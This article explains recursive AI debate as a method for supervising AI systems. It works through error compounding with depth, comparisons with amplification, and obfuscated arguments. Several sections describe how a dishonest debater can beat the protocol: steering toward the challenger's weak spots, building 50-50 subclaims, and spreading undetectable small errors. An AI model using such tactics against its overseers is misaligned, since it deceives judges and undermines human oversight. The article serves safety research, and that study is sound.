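# How small errors at each step add up in deep recursive AI debates

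## What is recursive debate, and where can errors enter it?

Recursive debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. One AI system answers a question and splits its answer into subclaims. A second system picks a subclaim it disputes, the first system splits that one in turn, and the process repeats until the disputed subclaim is small enough for a human judge to decide. The judge never reads the full argument. If both systems argue well, the ruling on the last subclaim settles the original question.

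Researchers have proved that this works, in a precise sense, when both systems play perfectly. Real systems make mistakes, and in a debate with many levels, a small error rate at each level can add up to a large one for the whole debate. Understanding how this happens requires knowing the rules of the game and exactly where the proofs depend on perfect play.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, introduced debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving recalls that the idea grew out of Christiano's search for ways to break a complex question into easier ones that a language model could answer honestly.

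Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each debater tries to win. Developers use the verdicts as a reward signal in training. After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate. To save human time, a model that predicts human verdicts can replace the human judge in most debates, so "judge" here means either a person or such a model.

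Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Many other considerations also matter to the choice, such as beaches, the weather in February, and Hawaii. Together, the possible points and the replies to them form a tree. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, but the debate follows only one path through it.

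One path can be evidence about the whole tree because each debater picks the best branch for its own side at each turn. Bob's best branch is the weakest part of Alice's case, so if he steers there and the case holds, it would have held elsewhere too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. An amateur who can only count the final score still learns something about an opening move by watching two strong players finish the game, but would learn much less from two careless players.

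*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to present-day use, in which one AI system, the coder, writes a large change to a program and another, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder responds by tracing through the function's steps. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

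### Counting primes

The clearest example in the 2018 paper is counting the prime numbers up to 2<sup>n</sup>. Testing a single number is quick, but there are 2<sup>n</sup> of them, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for the exact count still takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps.

In this kind of debate, the *prover* defends a claim and splits it into subclaims, and the *challenger* disputes it. In the prime-counting example, the prover states how many primes are in the full range and how many are in the lower half. Subtracting one from the other gives the prover's count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one half-count is also false, because two correct half-counts would add up to a correct total. The challenger names a half whose count is wrong, the prover splits that half, and they repeat this until the claim is about a single number, which the judge tests.

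For example, the prover might claim that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Round | Claim in dispute | Prover's counts for the halves | True counts | Challenger names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
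| 4 | 1 prime in 15–16 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and the prover loses. The prover could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but eventually either the numbers would not add up or it would have to call a composite number prime. The judge does four additions and one primality test. Doubling the range adds one round, so a count up to 2<sup>n</sup> takes n rounds.

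### From primes to any computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the same scheme for any computation of T steps, not only those involving primes. The prover claims that a program starting in one state ends in another after T steps, where a state is the full contents of the program's memory plus its current position. The prover then gives the program's state after T/2 steps. The challenger says which half contains the false part, and the next round deals only with that half. After about log<sub>2</sub> T rounds, the dispute concerns a single step, and the judge checks whether that step leads from one state to the next.

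This is bisection, and it shrinks problems fast. A computation of a million steps needs twenty rounds, since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. The judge must read a midpoint state in every round, so these states must be short enough to read. Irving and colleagues point out that ordinary arguments can take the same shape. A long chain of reasoning becomes a shallow tree if the prover states the conclusion of the first half and the debate then continues in only one of the halves.

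*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general form. A claim splits into q subclaims, each of which splits into q more, for d levels, where q is the *width* of the debate and d its *depth*. The *aggregator*, a rule that all sides accept in advance, turns the answers to the subclaims into the answer to the claim above. In bisection the width is 2, the depth is log<sub>2</sub> T, and the aggregator is "both must be true". Other aggregators allow some subclaims to fail. For example, a claim in social science might count as true if most of the published papers in its area are correct and support it. Each claim at the bottom of the tree is one question for the judge, whom theory papers call an oracle. The tree contains q<sup>d</sup> of these questions, and a single debate reaches one.

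### Where the theorem uses perfect play

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question (for example, as its square), however long the computation runs. Examples are simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps and working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go. The judge in the theorem is a fast algorithm, which without the debaters could solve only problems that have fast solutions.

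The proof takes two lines, because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has the form

∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> … H(question, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1.

In words, the prover has an opening statement x<sub>0</sub> such that, whatever the challenger replies (x<sub>1</sub>), the prover has a further statement x<sub>2</sub>, and so on, until the judge H says yes. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's 2019 debate experiments with people, gives the converse, that debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE, because a computer can search through all possible debates one at a time, with memory for only one transcript. Together, the two results are summarized as DEBATE = PSPACE.

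The theorem's use of ∃ and ∀ assumes perfect play. ∃ ("there exists") is true if there is even one winning statement among billions of losing ones, and the theorem assumes the prover finds it. ∀ ("for all") covers every reply the challenger could make, but the actual debate contains only one. That reply can represent the rest only if the challenger never overlooks a better one. Each further round adds a symbol and another assumption of this kind.

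In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. They write that no practical system can play optimally, so near-optimal play is what matters. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they described this hope as "far from a solid argument".

### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol's guarantee has two parts, completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover wins with probability at least c, whatever the challenger does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, an honest challenger holds the prover's chance of winning to at most s, whatever the prover does. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require c to be above one half and s to be below it. Bisection with a reliable judge achieves the ideal values, c = 1 and s = 0.

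These guarantees hold against any opponent, however devious and even with unlimited computing time, but they assume that the honest side follows its prescribed strategy without error.

For a true claim, the honest prover in bisection runs the computation once and reports the real midpoint every time, so it doesn't matter which halves the challenger names. If the current claim is false, at least one of its halves is false. The honest challenger reruns the computation and names a false half, so the next claim is false too, and the judge ends up with a false claim about a single step. If the challenger names a true half even once, this argument no longer holds. In the prime example, naming 1–8 in the first round would leave the prover with the true claim that there are four primes up to 8, which the prover can defend honestly to the end and win. Li and colleagues find that the original PSPACE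 result also requires the challenger to determine which subclaim is flawed. This may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did.

### Four places where an error can enter

**A wrong answer by the prover** matters when the original claim is true, since a prover with a false claim has to give wrong answers anyway. Suppose the prover correctly says that there are six primes up to 16 but counts three in the lower half instead of four. To keep the total at six, it must then claim three in the upper half instead of two. Whichever half the challenger picks, an honest prover now has to defend a false claim. It also can't withdraw its count and start again, at least under the rules of Irving and colleagues, where a debater who switches arguments loses.

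**The challenger may choose the wrong branch.** This threatens soundness, and OpenAI's experiments with debates over tricky physics puzzles suggest that the danger is real. Barnes and colleagues found that the honest debater often could not keep the dishonest one on the flawed part of its argument. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. These debates were free-form, and this problem was one reason the team moved to explicit recursion on a single subclaim. The finding is therefore better evidence for using a recursive format than for how often challengers choose wrongly within one. Some arguments also have flaws that neither debater can locate with reasonable effort.

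**The split may not support the claim above it.** Every subclaim can then be true while the conclusion is false, and a challenger who looks for a false subclaim will find none. Barnes and colleagues report that dishonest arguments often worked this way: they broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were individually true. In one of their sample debates, which involves counting primes, the dishonest side says there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the statement is true (5 and 7), but a debater who has also counted the primes up to and including 5 has counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the statement is false. As long as the wording stays vague, the debater can choose whichever reading suits the part under attack.

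The formal protocols use rules and assumptions to exclude bad splits. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the prover loses at once if the aggregator, applied to its answers, does not return the claim it is defending. Li and colleagues also assume that a person can easily verify that a split is valid, and they accept that the aggregator may reject some correct splits because these are hard to verify. This approach is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for open-ended questions, where the prover may have to spell out what the question means before offering any evidence. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives this case as one where a single mistake could ruin everything that follows.

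**The judge can reach the wrong verdict.** The last claim is small but can still be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that ends with the judge deciding whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others, without knowing what a functor is. They think a person with basic mathematics could manage it, though they expect readers to feel uneasy. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If a trained model replaces the human judge, it adds mistakes of its own. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open whether debate can still verify computations when the judge is wrong about some set of questions.

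The judge gives only one verdict, however deep the debate goes, but a wrong verdict reverses the result no matter how well both sides have debated. The debaters can make mistakes at every level. In the million-step bisection, a prover with a true claim has to state twenty midpoints correctly, and a challenger facing a false claim has to pick a false half twenty times in a row.

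## How fast does a small error rate grow with depth?

A challenger who must pick a false half twenty times in a row will sometimes make a mistake. The rough estimate here of how often this happens is not a published result, and its error rates are illustrative. The estimate assumes that the original claim is false, the prover defends it without making a mistake, and the judge rules correctly on the last small claim. At each level, the challenger independently has a probability ε of naming a true subclaim by mistake. The challenger loses the debate after one such mistake, because nobody can go back and choose again.

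The challenger therefore has to get every level right. The chance of that is 1 − ε for one level, (1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> for two, and for a debate of depth d

P(false claim defeated) = (1 − ε)<sup>d</sup>.

A debate over the number of primes up to 2<sup>64</sup> takes 64 rounds of bisection. A challenger with a 1% error rate per round stays on the flawed path through all 64 about 53% of the time. With a 0.1% error rate, it does so about 94% of the time.

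| Depth d | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 53% | 94% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

For small ε the formula is close to e<sup>−εd</sup>, so the challenger's chance of winning depends mainly on εd, the expected number of mistakes. That chance drops to one half at a depth of about 0.69/ε, which is 69 levels at an error rate of 1% and 693 levels at 0.1%. Beyond that depth, a prover with a false claim wins more often than not, so the debate is no longer sound.

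This also limits how much an onlooker can learn from a prover's victory. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, told Filan (2021) that a debate transcript should convince a judge only if the judge assumes optimal play everywhere else. Under the formula, if half of all claims are false and true claims always survive, a prover's win after 64 levels at a 1% error rate raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 68%. At a 0.1% error rate, the probability rises to 94%.

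### The error budget

Now fix a target error δ, the chance of a wrong result that one is willing to accept. The chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the chances at each level, which is dε. An error rate of

ε ≤ δ/d

is therefore low enough, and for small δ there is almost no room to exceed it. With a 5% target, 64 levels allow one mistake in 1,280 choices, and 20 levels allow one in 400.

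The tolerable error rate per choice is low, but it falls slowly as the debate covers more steps. Doubling the depth of a bisection halves the tolerable rate but squares the number of steps covered. Going from a million steps to a trillion lowers the tolerable rate from one mistake in 400 choices to one in 800.

Splitting each claim into more parts makes the debate shallower. If the prover divides each claim into 16 parts instead of two, 64 levels become 16, and at a 1% error rate the challenger's chance of success rises from 53% to 85%. However, finding the false part among 16 is harder than finding it among two. Each 16-way choice replaces four two-way choices, so the wider split helps only if its error rate stays below about 4%. Some questions also have no shallow debate. Irving and colleagues point out that even an average over a large data set requires debating smaller and smaller subsets,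 with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the number of items.

### What happens to the PSPACE guarantee

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as limited but error-free, and suggested adding randomness to the theory to study nearly optimal play. Even the simple random error used here changes what debate can do.

A computation of T steps needs a depth of log<sub>2</sub> T. Putting this into the formula gives

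(1 − ε)<sup>log<sub>2</sub> T</sup> = T<sup>log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ε)</sup>,

so for a constant error rate, success falls as a power of T. At ε = 10% the power is about −0.15. The challenger catches a false claim about a million steps 12% of the time, and a false claim about a trillion steps 1.5% of the time. That sounds poor, but compare it with pure guessing. A challenger who picks halves at random has ε = 1/2 and succeeds with probability 1/T, exactly as if the judge had tested one random step. On a trillion steps, the challenger who errs 10% of the time does about 15 billion times better than that.

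Repetition can make up for losses of this size. If true claims always survive, one can run the debate many times and reject the claim as soon as any run exposes a flaw. At ε = 10%, a false claim about a million steps fails in about one run out of eight, provided that mistakes in different runs are independent. Li and colleagues make a similar calculation for a protocol in which the challenger samples subclaims at random and finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. Here ρ, the fractional block sensitivity, measures how strongly errors in subclaims affect the claim above, so a stable split has a small ρ. With 1/ρ in place of 1 − ε, a single run reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>, so they repeat the debate about ρ<sup>d</sup> log n times for a question of length n. At their standard depth, which is proportional to log n, the number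 of runs grows only polynomially with n.

PSPACE needs more depth than this. In the theorem of Irving and colleagues, the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and even counting primes up to 2<sup>n</sup> takes n levels. With n levels, the probability of success is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which falls exponentially, so the number of repetitions needed to compensate grows exponentially. To avoid this, ε must shrink as the problem grows. If a question is ten times as long, the challenger's error rate must be a tenth as high when the depth is n, and a hundredth as high when the depth grows as n<sup>2</sup>.

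If ε is fixed, the depth of a single debate can be no more than about 0.69/ε, however long the question is. Irving and colleagues show that debates with a fixed number of rounds correspond to one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes inside PSPACE in which each level adds one more "there exists" or "for all". So a fixed error rate, however small, limits the problems a single debate can decide to those in a fixed level of the hierarchy.

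Other recursive systems also get their power from depth. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies language models that call themselves on subtasks. It proves that recursion to a constant depth has no advantage over a model working in a single context, while unbounded depth gives exponentially more computational power. It also names error accumulation as a risk that grows with depth.

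In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a separate loss, which comes from flaws that are too hard to find rather than from occasional slips. They argue that if the debaters have only polynomial computing time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast randomized algorithm can check.

### Errors on one path and errors in a whole tree

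A debate follows one path, so a mistake that a debater would have made on another branch does no harm. Other methods for supervising AI use every branch. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the combined result, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round. After many rounds, the model approximates a huge team of people, each working on one small piece. Solving problems through small, separate pieces like this is called factored cognition.

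Debate and amplification should be about equally powerful with perfect play, but errors make their power differ. Irving and colleagues match debate to the definition of PSPACE based on games of polynomial length, and amplification to the definition based on recursion of polynomial depth.

Take a tree in which a claim counts as true only if all q of its subclaims do, and suppose that the original claim is true. Each question at the bottom gets a wrong answer with probability ε, independently, and the combining step adds no errors. Write p<sub>k</sub> for the chance that a claim k levels above the bottom gets the right answer. Then

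p<sub>0</sub> = 1 − ε,  p<sub>k+1</sub> = p<sub>k</sub><sup>q</sup>,  and so  p<sub>d</sub> = (1 − ε)<sup>q<sup>d</sup></sup>.

The exponent is q<sup>d</sup> for the tree, compared with d for the debate. While errors are still rare, each extra level of debate adds ε to the total error, whereas each extra level of the tree multiplies it by q. Six levels of halving produce 64 bottom questions, so at ε = 1% a tree six levels deep is right 53% of the time, the same as a debate 64 levels deep. Keeping the total error to 5% at 20 levels allows one mistake in 400 choices for the debate and one in about 21 million answers for the tree.

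Under an "all must be true" rule, the tree also ends up rejecting nearly every claim, while a debate with an unreliable challenger accepts too many false ones. One wrong "no" anywhere in the tree makes it reject a true claim. A false claim with a single false part is accepted only if that part receives a wrong "yes" and every other part receives a right one, which has a probability below ε. If the answers are numbers, as in counting primes, a wrong subanswer will usually make the total wrong whether the original claim was true or false.

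Debate has a smaller exponent, but it moves some of the opportunities for error from the human to the debaters. In the discussion under the online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah distinguishes two assumptions. Amplification needs a person who can find a good way to split any question and combine the answers. Debate needs only that a tree exists whose steps a person can check, but the debaters must be strong enough to find the whole tree.

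Experiments with whole-tree methods show errors passing upwards. Christiano and colleagues trained a model to predict an item's position after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle, with each level of recursion roughly halving the number of repetitions. Accuracy was slightly lower on questions one level deeper, because each answer required several correct answers from the level below. The model was also always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating, which added further error. Even so, across five such toy tasks, amplification learned almost as fast as training on the correct answers, so the accumulation was manageable there. However, a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments give no evidence about the mistakes people make when breaking down real questions.

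The results were worse on a less tidy task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a model that summarizes passages of a book and then summarizes the summaries. Errors at the lower levels compounded as the model combined summaries, leading to large errors at the top. Training on the full tree of tasks did not improve performance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a related chain, in which each AI assistant helps people evaluate the next, more capable one. The paper leaves open whether mistakes grow along the chain, or whether groups of agents, or agents trained to look for errors, could reduce them.

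Errors grow somewhat less when the combining step can repair mistakes, which the recursion above rules out. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024, split problems, solve the pieces and merge the results. One task was to take a given letter from every word in a list and join the letters together. Mistakes in the pieces often carried over into the merged answer, but the model recovered from some of them when told it could fix mistakes while merging. With examples of the task in the prompt, splitting did not help on lists of fewer than 20 words, but somewhere between 20 and 50 words it overtook the best non-recursive method. So splitting a problem can still give better results despite accumulated errors, if solving it all at once fails more often.

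*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) goes further and argues for depth. It considers a hierarchy of AI agents in which the top agent permanently keeps whatever the others report to it. If that agent reads all N findings itself, it stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. With k tiers, it reads only N<sup>1/k</sup> summaries, so the probability rises to (1 − ε)<sup>N<sup>1/k</sup></sup>. For 10,000 findings at ε = 1%, this probability is 37% with two tiers and 90% with four.

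This seems to contradict the tree recursion because the formula assumes that a summary has the same error rate as a raw finding, as if mistakes lower down disappeared along with the agents that made them. That assumption is reasonable for dead ends and muddled working, but it fails when a summary repeats a false finding, because the mistake then moves up a tier, as it does in the recursion.

### When the assumptions fail

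The formula for debate assumes the same error rate at every level. If the rates differ, the chance of success is the product of each level's chance of success, and it is slightly lower than with equal rates of the same average. For example, if 8 levels have an 8% error rate and 56 have none, the average is 1% and the chance of success is 51%, compared with 53% if all 64 levels have a 1% error rate.

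A steady trend in the error rate matters more. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger's first task is to check a count for half the range, and the last is to check two numbers, so mistakes might well become rarer further down. If ε starts at 10% and halves at every level, the chance of success never falls below 81%, however deep the debate goes. But the error rate could also rise with depth, which would make the formula too optimistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into difficult or even intractable ones.

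The formula assumes that errors are independent, which usually makes it too pessimistic. A challenger who is weak in some subject will tend to make several mistakes in the same debate, but the first is enough to lose it, so the rest don't change the result. Suppose a challenger is faultless on nine topics out of ten and errs 10% of the time at each level on the tenth. The average error rate is 1%, but over 64 levels this challenger wins 90% of debates instead of the 53% the formula predicts. *Tree of Problems* (2024) makes the same point about whole trees. If 100 problems have eight subproblems each, and a model gets 40 of the 800 subproblems wrong, the mistakes can spoil 40 problems when they are spread out, or as few as five when they are concentrated.

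The drawback of this bunching is that nearly all the failures fall on the weak topic. On that topic, the challenger wins only about one debate in 850, and rerunning the debate a few times hardly helps. The error budget holds even when mistakes are related, because the chance of failure is never more than the sum of the error chances at each level. With 64 levels and a 1% chance of error at each, the chance of success is at least 36%.

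The calculations so far treat errors as random, but a dishonest prover can cause them by choosing how to split each claim and where to put the falsehood. Suppose the challenger never errs on nine kinds of split out of ten, and errs 10% of the time on the tenth. If all ten kinds are equally likely, the average error rate is 1% and the chance of success over 64 levels is 53%. If the prover can produce the tenth kind every time, the chance of success is 0.1%. The challenger's error rate therefore has to stay within the budget δ/d even on the worst split the prover can find. Barnes and Christiano describe how a prover can make splits that are nearly as bad as possible, by supporting the false answer with a subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true. The challenger then knows that something is wrong but can only guess where, so ε is close to one half.

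Irving and colleagues saw opponents find weak points in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, its mistakes were spread over many pairs of digits. When two debaters chose them, the successful lies mostly involved 8 and 9, as when a liar passed off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater was choosing pixels too, and overall accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate, so steering can help honest debaters as well as liars. However, these were the judge's errors, and a challenger's weak points may be harder to find.

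Steering also threatens true claims, and can eliminate debate's advantage over whole-tree methods when it does. Suppose an honest prover's mistakes sit at fixed places in the tree and the challenger can predict where. The challenger can then lead the debate to one of them, so a mistake anywhere is enough for the prover to lose. A tree with six levels of halving contains 63 splits. At a 1% error rate per split, an honest prover gets through six levels 94% of the time if the challenger can't predict the mistakes, but only 53% of the time if the challenger can, because all 63 splits then have to be right.

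## What happens when neither debater can find the flawed step?

A challenger who makes occasional mistakes still usually knows which subclaim is false. A dishonest prover can prevent this by building an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it efficiently, so at each split the challenger can only guess which subclaim is false.

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in December 2020, after running into it in debates between people. Irving and others had warned years earlier that optimal play might require an impossible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that a dishonest debater could often create the problem on purpose, in plain language. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could produce wrong results.

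### A composite number with no known factor

The standard example relies on the fact that computers can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but no known fast algorithm finds the factors of one that isn't.

One can know that a number is composite without knowing any of its factors. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>298</sup> by 299 leaves 140, so 299 is not prime, but the calculation does not show what divides it. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, refines this idea.

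Suppose a dishonest prover claims that 299 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 17.3. So the prover claims that 299 has no factor from 2 to 17, and splits this into "none from 2 to 9" and "none from 10 to 17". The challenger has run the test and knows that one of these is false, but it has to know where the factor is to name the false one. The factor is 13, so the challenger wins only by choosing 10 to 17, then 10 to 13, then 12 to 13, and then 13.

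With 299 the challenger can try all 16 candidates. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has factored. Their prover picks a dividing point where a factor seems equally likely on either side. A challenger who could reliably name the false half could repeat this until it had factored the number. The prover doesn't know the factors either, and needs to do almost no work to put the challenger in this position.

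### The odds of guessing

If one of the q subclaims is false at every level, a guess is right with probability 1/q, and d guesses in a row are all right with probability

P(guessing reaches the flaw) = 1/q<sup>d</sup>.

For 299, that chance is one in 16. At a depth of 20, it is one in 1,048,576. For RSA-2048, the path takes more than 1,000 halvings, so the chance is below one in 10<sup>300</sup>.

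Wider splits can help a challenger who makes occasional slips, but they don't help one who guesses. Five levels of 16-way splits lead to the same million or so bottom claims as twenty halvings, so the odds are the same. Exploring the whole tree also takes about q<sup>d</sup> steps, as Li and colleagues note, so guessing loses all the efficiency that debate gained by following a single path. It also makes training impractical because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, developers would have to run about q<sup>d</sup> debates to see one in which the challenger catches the flaw.

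A false argument with many flaws is easier to catch, but a prover can make each flaw too small to detect. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a counting debate in which both debaters know the true count for a huge range but have only rough estimates for its parts. The prover overstates the total by eight, then adds about four to its estimate for each half so that the halves add up to the false total. The challenger's estimates are too rough to expose an excess of four, so it picks a half at random. The prover then splits that half's excess again, into about two and two.

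Each random choice excludes about half of the remaining errors. After three choices, about one of the eight errors is left, and every further choice has an even chance of excluding it. After 20 choices, the challenger ends up at an error in about one of every 131,000 debates.

### The physics debates

The problem emerged from experiments at OpenAI in which people played the AI systems. Barnes and colleagues took physics questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Both understood the question well, but the judge did not. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. Early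 free-form debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

An early obfuscated argument appeared in 2019, when Beth Barnes debated both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, Barnes argued that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. It seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would therefore go further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

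By late 2020, the team believed it could build arguments like this for every physics question it had studied. Barnes and Christiano published three such arguments as trees, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by going through every node, and at the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

Their recipe relies on 50–50 subclaims and works most cleanly in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the prover picks an unrelated statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, since in logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and the challenger has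 no idea which. The prover can defend each claim in the same way with a new 50–50 statement, giving four claims of which one is false, then eight, and so on.

The judge sees a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw. The steps that the judge checks are all correct if the argument is honest and almost all correct if it is obfuscated. In one honest tree that Barnes and Christiano examined, about 30 nodes covered less than half of the argument, and the largest disagreement at the bottom was over whether a step was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be correct. Siding with the honest debater often required the judge to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only a 29% chance.

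Better judges can't help if the debaters themselves don't know where the flaw is. Careless judging was a separate problem. The team got poor judgments from online workers, so it began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The evidence that people can do this reliably is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not shown it robustly by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could get good at it with practice, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes added that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later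 experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not necessarily fill the gap, because it tests whether debate helps a weaker judge on questions with checkable answers, and distinguishes its protocol from those designed to deal with obfuscated arguments.

### When the problem arises

Barnes and Christiano give several conditions, all of which have to hold:

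- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to reach one of them.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.
- There are honest arguments of the same kind, which are also long and which a few flaws would also ruin.
- The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one.

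Li and colleagues give an extreme case of the first condition. Suppose a claim needs a majority of 99 papers to support it, and the prover says that 50 do. One bad paper among the 50 overturns the claim, and the challenger may have to check all 50 to find it.

Because of the last two conditions, the judge can't simply refuse to trust such arguments. If the judge accepts any argument in which the challenger fails to expose a flaw, dishonest provers will win with obfuscated arguments. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the challenger insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest challenger can defeat any long but correct argument by claiming that it contains one. Barnes therefore sees this as a problem of completeness, because rejecting everything that might be obfuscated keeps out false claims but also many true ones.

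AI systems could easily meet these conditions, because they learn a great deal from patterns in data. A model may answer a physics question quickly using concepts that the judge lacks, while the only argument a layperson can follow is long and has a very different structure. The model can then use those concepts to recognize that the conclusion is wrong, but they don't help it find the bad step. Experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could, in reasonable time, write out a supporting argument that a layperson could check.

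### Replies that did not settle it

**The judge can ask how likely the challenger would be to find a flaw if one existed.** This works in the prime example, which Barnes and Christiano don't think would defeat a real debate. The honest side can offer a fairly short proof that the primality test is correct. Mathematicians are good at finding mistakes in short proofs, so if the opponent can't find a mistake, that is good evidence that there isn't one. But failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is hardly evidence that none exists, because everyone would expect to fail.

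In other cases, the honest debater may not know how easy a flaw would be to find, or may know it only from experience. Barnes found some of the mechanics arguments suspicious because energy arguments are usually simpler, but expected to have no such instincts about quantum physics. A judge also can't check a claim like "this approach feels messy to me." A second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated has the same problem.

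One option is to look for signs of obfuscation. Dishonest argument trees are long, and they don't follow the reasoning by which anyone would have reached the conclusion. But honest trees often have both features too, because an honest debater has to replace its shortcuts and intuitions with steps that the judge can follow.

The team changed the scoring to let debaters give conditional probabilities. In the logic example, the challenger could then say that "A implies F" is 50% likely, but 0% likely if A is true. This expresses exactly what the challenger knows, but it doesn't tell anyone which branch to follow. Under another rule, debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the branch, and an honest debater regains those points by exposing a flaw. Barnes told Filan that this rule uses the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is. A debater without that knowledge would keep losing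 points and almost never regain them. Barnes concluded that changes to the rules could fix evasiveness and ambiguity, but that obfuscated arguments needed a completely different approach.

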